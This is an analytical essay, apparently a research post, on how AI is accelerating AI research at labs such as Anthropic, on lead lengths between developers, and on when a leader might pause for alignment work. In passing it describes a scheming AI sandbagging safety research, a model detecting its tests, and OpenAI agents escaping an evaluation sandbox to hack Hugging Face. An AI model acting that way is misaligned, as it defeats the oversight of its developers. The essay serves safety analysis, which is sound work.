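The best outside evidence on capabilities research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models had improved over the past year at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The METR staff involved were equal to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the internal data they saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff surveys for each team. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems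 build better AI systems.)

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

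METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the index, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

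METR says its estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended and more automation could raise them further. For alignment, the bias towards verifiable tasks matters most. The best-measured gains are in abilities suited to research with a clear score, and they provide little evidence about how much AI can help with conceptual work.

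METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new ideas would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's findings. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. thezvi wanted fewer redactions and thought Congress should subpoena the full report of about 100 pages. McCandlish's reason is serious for a company that might later rely on a lead, because the details that would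 let outsiders check the speedup could also shorten that lead. But the redactions also mean that a government deciding whether to support a pause would have to trust the most important evidence without being able to check it.

### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but allowed that the true factor might exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according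 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's later estimates were also below a doubling. thezvi reports a figure of at least 1.5 from the document Anthropic published in September with its model Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimates are closer than they look. METR's assessment is reasonable evidence that the acceleration continued after September, but weak evidence that it has passed a factor of two.

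The exact figure matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, whereas the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

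The policy's baseline is stricter than METR's in one respect. METR compared the past year with an earlier average, so if that earlier period was unusually slow, Anthropic could be going twice as fast as the average without going twice as fast as its best earlier stretch. But staff already had some AI help in 2025, so METR's comparison understates the difference from a world without AI. The threshold also covers what Anthropic expects, as well as what it has observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold even with the models it had in mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

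In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't accounted for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. A leader that used the same kind of survey to decide when to start a pause could easily start late.

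### Twice the progress from ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two. She thinks of a model's capability as the product of training compute and what Anthropic has called "compute multipliers", improvements in methods that get more out of the same compute. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If a is the growth from better methods and c the growth from extra training compute, and only the first accelerates, doubling the total requires

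speedup of better methods = (2(a + c) − c) / a = 2 + c/a

The answer is 2.5 if training compute contributes half as much growth as better methods, and 3 if it contributes the same amount. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.

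Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company that has done research at double speed for a year needs more labour for each new improvement than it did at the start. Cotra's estimate for the present is therefore about ten, which she compares to a bubble where every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside.

Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR gave those reports very little weight, so the agreement shouldn't add much confidence. A simpler calculation gives a much lower answer. Under Redwood Research's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, making progress 1.9 times as fast requires only 3.2 times the labour. Kwa's central estimate of output per researcher, from an earlier period, was about 2.5. Cotra raises the figure from about three to ten by allowing for training compute and for ideas becoming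 harder to find. Both allowances are sensible, but nobody has publicly measured either for Anthropic. Anthropic's labour speedup for capabilities research was probably between three and ten times in October 2026.

The result also bears on whether labour and compute are complements. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone can at most double the pace of research. If methods improved 2.5 times as fast, that would rule out those values, unless compute for experiments also started growing faster. METR's published conclusion covers only training compute, so it leaves that possibility open. METR's full report may contain some of the company data on this question that Cunningham and colleagues had asked for.

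### How much of the research AI does

AI companies also measure how much of the research AI does, which isn't the same as how much faster the research goes. On Anthropic's automation index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

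If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The rest of the acceleration would have to come from help with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI contributes mainly as an assistant and not yet by doing research entirely on its own.

Anthropic has also reported a 52-fold speedup in a test of making training code run faster. This is a gain on one task with an obvious score, and even if real training code ran that much faster, research would speed up only to the extent that slow code had been holding it back. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities, so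 this claim is also about tasks rather than research as a whole.

These figures don't separate alignment from capabilities. Anthropic may be able to separate them, because the data it gave METR included surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping. Self-reports are a poor measure of the size of a speedup, but they might show whether people working on alignment get less help than colleagues who train models.

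### Which kind of research AI helps more

In the absence of measurements, people have argued about which tasks AI should find easier. One of the more detailed attempts is a forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which asks which areas of AI research will first go ten times as fast as they do now. The author rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher number meaning that the factor favours an early speedup. Each rating combined the author's own judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Averaged over the five areas on each side, they come to:

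| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether the work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Dependence on labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
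| Papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The author concludes that most capabilities research will reach a tenfold speedup before safety research does, though the ratings for the two overlap. The highest-rated areas are agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and the efficiency of training and running models. Alignment theory is rated lowest. But AI control, which limits the damage a misaligned system could do, and tests for dangerous capabilities are both rated higher than research on pretraining methods, which needs a lot of compute.

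The ratings don't translate into speedups or dates, and the author, who spent about a week on them, warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight on compute brings the averages to 5.9 and 6.0, which nearly removes the gap. Leaving out the danger of sabotage hardly changes the result. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether a lack of clear feedback slows safety research more than a shortage of compute slows capabilities research.

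#### Reasons to expect a gap

The strongest reason to expect capabilities research to speed up more than alignment research is that it gets quick, measurable feedback. Someone who changes a training method can see within hours whether the model predicts text better, and an AI system can try the next change without asking anyone. Alignment researchers often have no comparable measure. When they do, people first have to choose and validate the benchmarks, as in the study of ten known failures.

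Clear feedback also makes it easier to train AI systems to do the research. A company can reward a model automatically for making code faster, but it needs a person, or a trusted judge, to reward it for a good argument about how a future system might deceive people. Companies also have good reason to put staff time and compute into automating capabilities research first, because they can sell the improved models.

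Mistakes can also be more serious in alignment research. A capabilities researcher can use a method that works without understanding why, and if it fails, the company loses some time and compute. An alignment method may fail only on a more capable system, when the company is already relying on it, so alignment researchers need to do more checking for the same apparent progress. Partial success is also less useful to them, because a method that almost prevents a system from scheming may not be enough, while a somewhat more capable model is useful immediately.

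AI systems may also do less for alignment research than they could. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found such a gap between safety and capabilities tasks. A scheming system would have much more reason to hold back on research meant to expose it than on research meant to make its successors more capable.

#### Reasons to expect a small gap, or none

The main reason to think capabilities research would speed up less than safety research is Greenblatt's point that safety research depends less on compute. Extra AI labour should therefore run into a shortage of chips later in safety research than in capabilities research.

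The two fields also share most of their tools. An AI system that writes reliable experiment code for a capabilities team can usually write it for an alignment team, and the alignment team gets this help without paying to develop it. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents handled the engineering on open-ended questions even when their conclusions were poor.

One commenter on the forecast argued that long tasks will be a bigger problem for capabilities research than the author assumed. If AI systems already do well at anything that takes a week, the obvious way to test whether a new one is better is to give it longer tasks. Researchers then have to wait for the results or find a quicker substitute. Many alignment tests are shorter, the commenter said. Alignment researchers have always used substitutes because they could never run the ultimate test, which is to give a system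 enough power to take over and see what it does. The commenter granted exceptions for efficiency research, which doesn't require measuring capability again, and for pretraining, which already has a good quick measure.

The argument is persuasive for tests of behaviour that shows up in a single conversation, but not for tests of failures that appear only after days of work. If alignment researchers use quick substitutes for those longer tests, someone still has to decide how far to trust the substitutes.

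Another suggestion was that some work benefits from quantity even when the quality is mediocre. Researchers testing a monitor, for instance, can use thousands of simple examples of an AI system inserting a hidden flaw into code. A thousand mediocre ideas for improving pretraining would be much less useful, because each one takes compute to test. This favours control research and tests for dangerous capabilities, which are the parts of safety work that look most like engineering.

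Given these arguments, it seems doubtful that a single ratio can describe how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research. AI may already help some control research as much as it helps most capabilities research, while helping alignment theory very little. A leading developer whose remaining safety problems are mostly conceptual should expect a larger gap between the two speedups than one that mainly needs to run more tests.

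Companies can also influence the size of the gap. They could build better benchmarks for safety, write detailed research proposals that agents can carry out, or let safety researchers use each new model for a month before the company uses it to improve capabilities. The forecast's author suggests the last option, which amounts to a short pause. If the model made safety research four times as fast, safety researchers would make four months of progress in that month, while capabilities research continued at its previous pace.

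### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

Greenblatt turned his view of the gap into a number for the AI 2040 alignment roadmap. In one of his estimates, the speedup of safety research is the speedup of capabilities labour raised to the power of 0.6:

safety speedup = (capabilities labour speedup)^0.6

Under the rule, when AI multiplies capabilities labour by 3, safety research speeds up 1.9-fold. A 15-fold increase in capabilities labour, the level of the roadmap's superhuman coder, speeds up safety research 5.1-fold, and a 100-fold increase speeds it up 16-fold. The gap between the two multipliers grows with the speedup. Greenblatt expects it to widen slightly more than under the rule beyond the superhuman coder, so 16 may be too high.

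His separate figure for the average speedup between the first two milestones, about threefold, agrees with the rule. The geometric mean of 3 and 15 is about 6.7, for which the rule gives a safety speedup of 3.1.

The 0.6 is not based on data. Greenblatt's record on capabilities also suggests caution, since thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below what METR found. That error shows that a well-informed researcher could misjudge the capabilities speedup even with some evidence, and there is less evidence about the safety speedup. The error doesn't show which way the rule is wrong.

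Like the threefold figure, the rule's result could measure either labour or progress. If the leader keeps advancing, whether alignment falls behind depends on which one it measures. The table compares both readings with capabilities progress, using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 and assuming no extra compute. For the labour reading, the last column applies the same exponent again to convert labour into progress.

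| Capabilities labour speedup | Capabilities progress | Safety speedup from the rule | Safety progress, if the rule gives progress | Safety progress, if the rule gives labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 46 | 8.2 | 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 16 | 16 | 4.6 |

If the rule's figure is for progress, safety research goes slightly faster than capabilities research in every row, because limits on compute slow capabilities research more than Greenblatt's discount slows safety research. If the figure is for labour, safety research falls behind, and with 100 times the labour it progresses little more than a third as fast as capabilities research.

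The last column is probably too pessimistic, since Greenblatt and Larsen expect labour to matter more in safety research than in capabilities research. With an exponent of 0.8 for labour in safety, safety research would become about three times as fast when capabilities labour rises tenfold, while capabilities research would become 3.5 times as fast. To keep up, safety research would need an exponent of about 0.92, which would mean it hardly depended on compute. That might be true of alignment theory, but not of research that trains and tests many models.

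### The rule applied to a six-month lead

The rule's result for the running example depends on what the tenfold speedup measures. If it measures labour in capabilities research, as Cotra's estimate for Anthropic does, the safety speedup is about 4, and a six-month pause yields 24 months of progress instead of 60. If the rule gives a speedup in safety labour rather than in progress, and compute limits both fields equally, the pause yields about 13 months.

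The lower estimate of Anthropic's labour speedup, 3.2, gives a safety speedup of about 2 and a yield of 12 months. Under the rule, a company in Anthropic's position in October 2026 that had stopped and spent six months on safety would have made one to two years of progress, or less on the labour reading. These figures are for staff who still use AI systems mainly as assistants. They also assume that the help AI gives capabilities researchers would transfer to safety as well as Greenblatt expects, which no published record from Anthropic confirms.

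The leader in the example could still get the full 60 months of safety work, but under the rule, a tenfold safety speedup would require its AI systems to multiply capabilities labour by 46. With no extra compute, those systems would make capabilities progress about eight times as fast. A leader that could do five years of alignment research in a six-month pause could therefore make about four years of capabilities progress in the six months after the pause.

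## How long leads are, and how fast followers catch up

In the running example, the leader is six months ahead. Measured gaps between AI developers range from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on the follower and the abilities tested.

### Measured gaps

The broadest comparisons use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed models. Most of the top open-weight models were Chinese, so the seven-month average probably reflects larger gaps in earlier years.

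Even on a single index, the length of a gap depends on how it is measured. The open-weight models trailed by eight points, which would normally take more than six months to gain, since leading models have improved by about 15 points a year since 2024. The four-month figure is probably lower because it is measured from the first closed model with at least the same score, and scores rise in jumps as new models come out.

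In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so followers seemed to be catching up. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index.

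Followers often appear closer to the leader on tests they choose themselves. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind, using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any results. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test of porting software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figures are probably the better guide to research, which consists largely of problems nobody has put in a benchmark.

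Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, produced the widest disagreement. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other interfaces. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that those models had come out 37 and seven days earlier, but argues that such results shouldn't settle the question. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind. It reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

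American companies are closer to one another. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). At that spread, voters would prefer the first company's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. On Epoch AI's index in May, the best public models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were three to four points behind OpenAI's, or roughly two to three and a half months at the usual rate of progress. The margins of error are larger than these gaps, so the true order could be different.

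The leading company also changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year. Since then no model has stayed there much more than three months, and the median is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company's lead can last longer, because it sometimes replaces its own leading model. Much of the movement comes from the timing of releases. A company falls another month behind the trend for leading models each month until it releases a new one, and between 2024 and early 2026 even OpenAI was at one point nearly six months behind.

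Six months is therefore closer to a country's lead than to a company's. If the US government persuaded all its leading companies to pause together, it might have about seven months before Chinese developers caught up. A single American company might have two or three months. At a tenfold speedup, the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top would yield about 16 months of alignment research.

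### What release dates miss

These gaps are measured between public release dates, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) argues that the true gap was wider because OpenAI had presumably had something like R1 for several months by then. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, which makes the gap more than four months.

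The lead between the companies' internal models is

internal lead = gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If two companies release equally good models a month apart, but the leader had used its model internally for five months before release and the follower for one, the internal lead is five months. A leader that kept its best systems for its own research could be much further ahead than its products suggest. This already happens to some extent. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered models that the company hadn't released, and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model. But a follower can also hold a model back, for instance because it has too few chips to serve customers. The leader would then overestimate its lead, because it knows only how long it has held its own models. Outsiders usually don't know how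 long either company has held its models.

Measured gaps also describe past progress. When Epoch AI finds that open models are four months behind, it means they match the closed models of four months ago. A leader planning a pause needs to know how long its followers will take to reach its current level, which depends on how fast they improve from now on.

### The catch-up formula

Suppose the leader is ahead by G months of progress, counted at the pace at which it covered that ground itself. During the pause the follower moves at f times that pace and the leader at l times. The follower then catches up after

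months until the follower catches up = G / (f − l)

If the leader stops completely, l is zero. A follower working three times as fast as the leader did over the same ground closes a six-month gap in two months. In the running example, this alone reduces the yield from 60 months of alignment research to 20.

If the leader slows to half speed instead of stopping, a follower moving at the leader's old pace takes twice as long to catch up. But if the lead is six months and the follower moves at three times that pace, catching up takes 2.4 months instead of two.

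A leader can also widen the gap before it stops. If AI speeds up its capabilities research to a times the old pace for t months, while the follower moves at b times the old pace, the gap becomes

new gap = G + t × (a − b)

For example, a leader that is six months ahead and triples its speed for three months, while the follower keeps to the old pace, finishes 12 months of progress ahead. The value of that larger gap depends on what the follower does next:

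| Leader before the pause | Follower during the pause | Gap in months of progress | Months until it catches up | Alignment progress at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 6 | 6 | 60 months |
| Old pace | Three times the old pace | 6 | 2 | 20 months |
| Three months at triple speed | Old pace | 12 | 12 | 120 months |
| Three months at triple speed | Triples its speed on reaching the level where the leader did | 12 | 6 | 60 months |
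| Three months at triple speed | Three times the old pace from the first day | 12 | 4 | 40 months |

The fourth row is the case to expect if AI systems of a given ability speed up research equally for everyone. The follower takes three months to reach the level where the leader sped up, then covers nine months of progress in three. The leader has doubled the gap in progress, but its lead in calendar time is still six months. The leader gains time only if it gets a speedup that the follower won't get on reaching the same level, for example because the leader has more chips. The leader also enters the pause with a more capable system, which may be harder to align.

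In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, begins with rivals three to nine months behind. By early 2026, AI has made its algorithmic progress 50% faster. Over a year, that would widen its lead by six months of progress if rivals had no such help. Its Chinese rival is about six months behind in mid-2026 but later gets within two months with the help of a stolen model.

Epoch AI's newsletter essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says AI research could widen real gaps in the next few years, because companies with more compute can run more copies of the best systems. The published gaps do not yet show this clearly. If a leader had progressed 1.9 times as fast for a year, as METR estimated for Anthropic, while a follower stayed at the old pace, a four-month lag would have grown to almost eight months. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose only from about three months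 in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The periods don't match exactly and METR studied a single company, but followers have probably sped up as well.

### How followers gain speed

Followers also have AI researchers, but weaker ones. scaling01 notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind would have AI that can complete tasks less than a third as long as the leader's AI can. The follower may also have fewer copies. If its AI researchers were as good as the leader's but a tenth as numerous, its research would be about three to four and a half times slower, using the earlier values of λ.

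The follower can avoid the first of these problems by renting the leader's models. If a leader releases its best system and then pauses to work on alignment, its rivals' engineers can use that system to write code and plan experiments for capabilities research, which could shorten the lead.

#### Training on the leader's outputs

A follower can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to large numbers of questions, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Researchers needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. One such model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest, with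 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34%.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute. This is one of the larger advantages available to followers, and it helps leaders much less. But Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that answers from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, and that learning to use them well is itself a research problem. A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's failure on the hardest hacking tasks. If that is right, distilled models may catch up on benchmarks sooner than they do in research.

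Distillation can help a follower match the leader but does little to help it pass the leader. This is reassuring for a leader that is racing, but less so for one that has paused, because its lead is gone as soon as the follower catches up.

#### Methods and models

Followers also learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs, and from knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

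A follower that knows a method still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Catching up therefore usually takes at least that long. In the example, the follower that closes a six-month gap in two months must already have a suitable training run under way or be able to improve a model it has.

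Stealing the model removes this delay. A thief who copies its parameters has the leader's current system as soon as they can get enough chips to run it, so the gap in the formula drops to zero. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 would stop ordinary criminals but not a determined government, and the paper estimates that the stolen model would make Chinese research nearly 50% faster. The thief would not necessarily get any safety research the leader had done since training the model.

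In 2023 Meta shared the parameters of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta lost little of a lead, because LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time, but the leak shows how quickly a company can lose control of a file that many people can access. A leader that pauses has to protect the same parameter file for months, while its rivals know exactly what they would gain from obtaining it.

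When a follower such as Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a model's parameters, every other developer can start from that model instead of its own. The leader is then at most as far ahead of its weakest competitors as it is of the best open model. AISI notes that a company can't withdraw a model once it has published the parameters.

### What slows followers down

Compute is the main obstacle for followers trying to catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI doubts that new ideas, copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. New ideas probably favour the richer company, since testing them takes a lot of compute and some of the best methods bring larger gains at larger scale. Leaders also copy their followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

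American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, are meant to preserve this advantage. Epoch AI thinks they make the gap between the two countries unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes the head of Zhipu as saying that it may be widening. It is less sure about later years, since Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad through cloud services, and eventually buy better domestic ones. Anthropic also argues that limited compute holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter rules, so its account of why they keep up deserves some caution, though Epoch AI's analysis supports its claim about compute.

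Export controls don't slow American rivals, so a leading American company that paused alone would have to rely on secrecy and on limiting access to its models. It could stop publishing methods, let fewer employees see them, and watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. But secrecy would also keep useful alignment methods from rivals. Some of those methods also make models more capable, so sharing them would shorten the leader's lead.

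A leader can limit access most by keeping its best model private or releasing it only to selected customers. Rivals then can't rent it or train on its answers, and they learn less about what is possible. But the leader loses income that it needs to pay for the chips its AI researchers run on. Income is a large part of the American companies' advantage. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

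Competitors could take some of that income quickly. If open-weight models are four months behind and the leader stops releasing new models, customers could download one as good as its best product after about four months, and might pay much less to use it. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. A leader planning a six-month pause would thus face its weakest sales in the last two months. It could cover the shortfall with money saved beforehand or by releasing the model it was trying to keep from its followers.

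## When to spend a lead, and what companies did in 2026

A company can spend its lead only once, so it has to choose when to stop. If it waits, its AI researchers become more capable and speed up alignment research more. But its systems also become more dangerous, and its rivals may narrow the gap.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI makes a company's alignment research three times as fast today and will make it ten times as fast in a year. The company is six months ahead, and it loses its whole lead if somebody steals its model during a pause.

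| When the company stops | Length of the pause in months | Speedup | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| In a year, with its lead intact | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| In a year, with two months of lead left | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| In a year, with a 30% chance of theft each month | 2.9 on average | 10 | 29 |
| In a year, after using one month of lead today to cut that chance to 5% | 4.5 on average | 10 | 45 |

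Waiting beats stopping today in every row of the table, and would as long as the company had more than 1.8 months of lead left. But a more capable system may need more work to align. If the amount of work tripled over the year, 60 months of progress would get the company about as far as 20 months would today, and the company would gain almost nothing by waiting. The table also doesn't account for the chance that the company loses control of its systems before it stops.

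### Stopping at the threshold for handoff

By default, the pause in the AI 2040 roadmap begins when the AI systems are just capable enough for handoff. If the leading company stopped sooner, it would have weaker AI researchers and less powerful systems to study. Going further would add danger but not much research, because Greenblatt and Larsen expect that by then progress will be limited by how fast people can understand and check the systems' results.

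This argument assumes the company can control its systems fairly safely up to the threshold. If it can't, it has a reason to stop earlier, though Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some extra risk at that stage to keep more time for preparing the handoff. A company with an unusually long lead could also stop early and still have enough time for a second pause at the threshold.

Poor security is a less obvious reason to slow down early. If Chinese developers advance mostly by copying leaked American models and methods, they slow down whenever the Americans do, so the Americans keep almost all of their lead.

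In other cases the company should go past the threshold before it stops, for example if it has a method that it is confident will prevent scheming in more capable systems, or if it wants those systems for something other than a handoff, such as a military advantage that would give it more time. A safety team that can't stop its own company may also have to wait for more capable systems, since only those could do even the basic work in the time available.

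The company also has to notice when it reaches the threshold. Rodriguez (2026) discusses rules that would make companies stop at such checkpoints, and points out that by the time a model triggers one, it already exists, so hackers could steal it or it could try to escape. The tests may also be misleading, since researchers who tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for safety found that it could tell it was being tested around half the time.

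### Christiano's case for slowing down now

In the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued for slowing down much sooner. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. In the version he and Wiblin published, Wiblin summarizes the recommendation as slowing down now until security, governance and risk management are good enough to make it possible to slow down later, "when it counts".

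The slowdown is therefore meant to make a later pause possible. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's reasons. He thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back, there is a good chance that somebody would steal it or that its techniques would leak. He also doubts that companies would notice problems in time. thezvi adds that after a theft, the company would be level with a rival less able to proceed safely, and would no longer be free to stop. The last two rows of the table show how a month spent on security could be worth several months, if it really made theft that much less likely.

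Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk of losing control in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would raise the chance of a takeover to about 50%. He admits that no model or comparable set of past events supports any of these numbers. He also doesn't expect progress to slow on its own, and according to BetaKit (2026), he told his audience there was no evidence of a slowdown coming in the next four years.

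Christiano's view seems to differ most from the roadmap's on how dangerous the period before the threshold is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. Christiano believes this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. These agents were not yet capable enough to run OpenAI's research for it, so on the roadmap's terms the incident is a reason to stop earlier. But based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company had working controls and hadn't applied them, which is easier to fix than controls that don't work.

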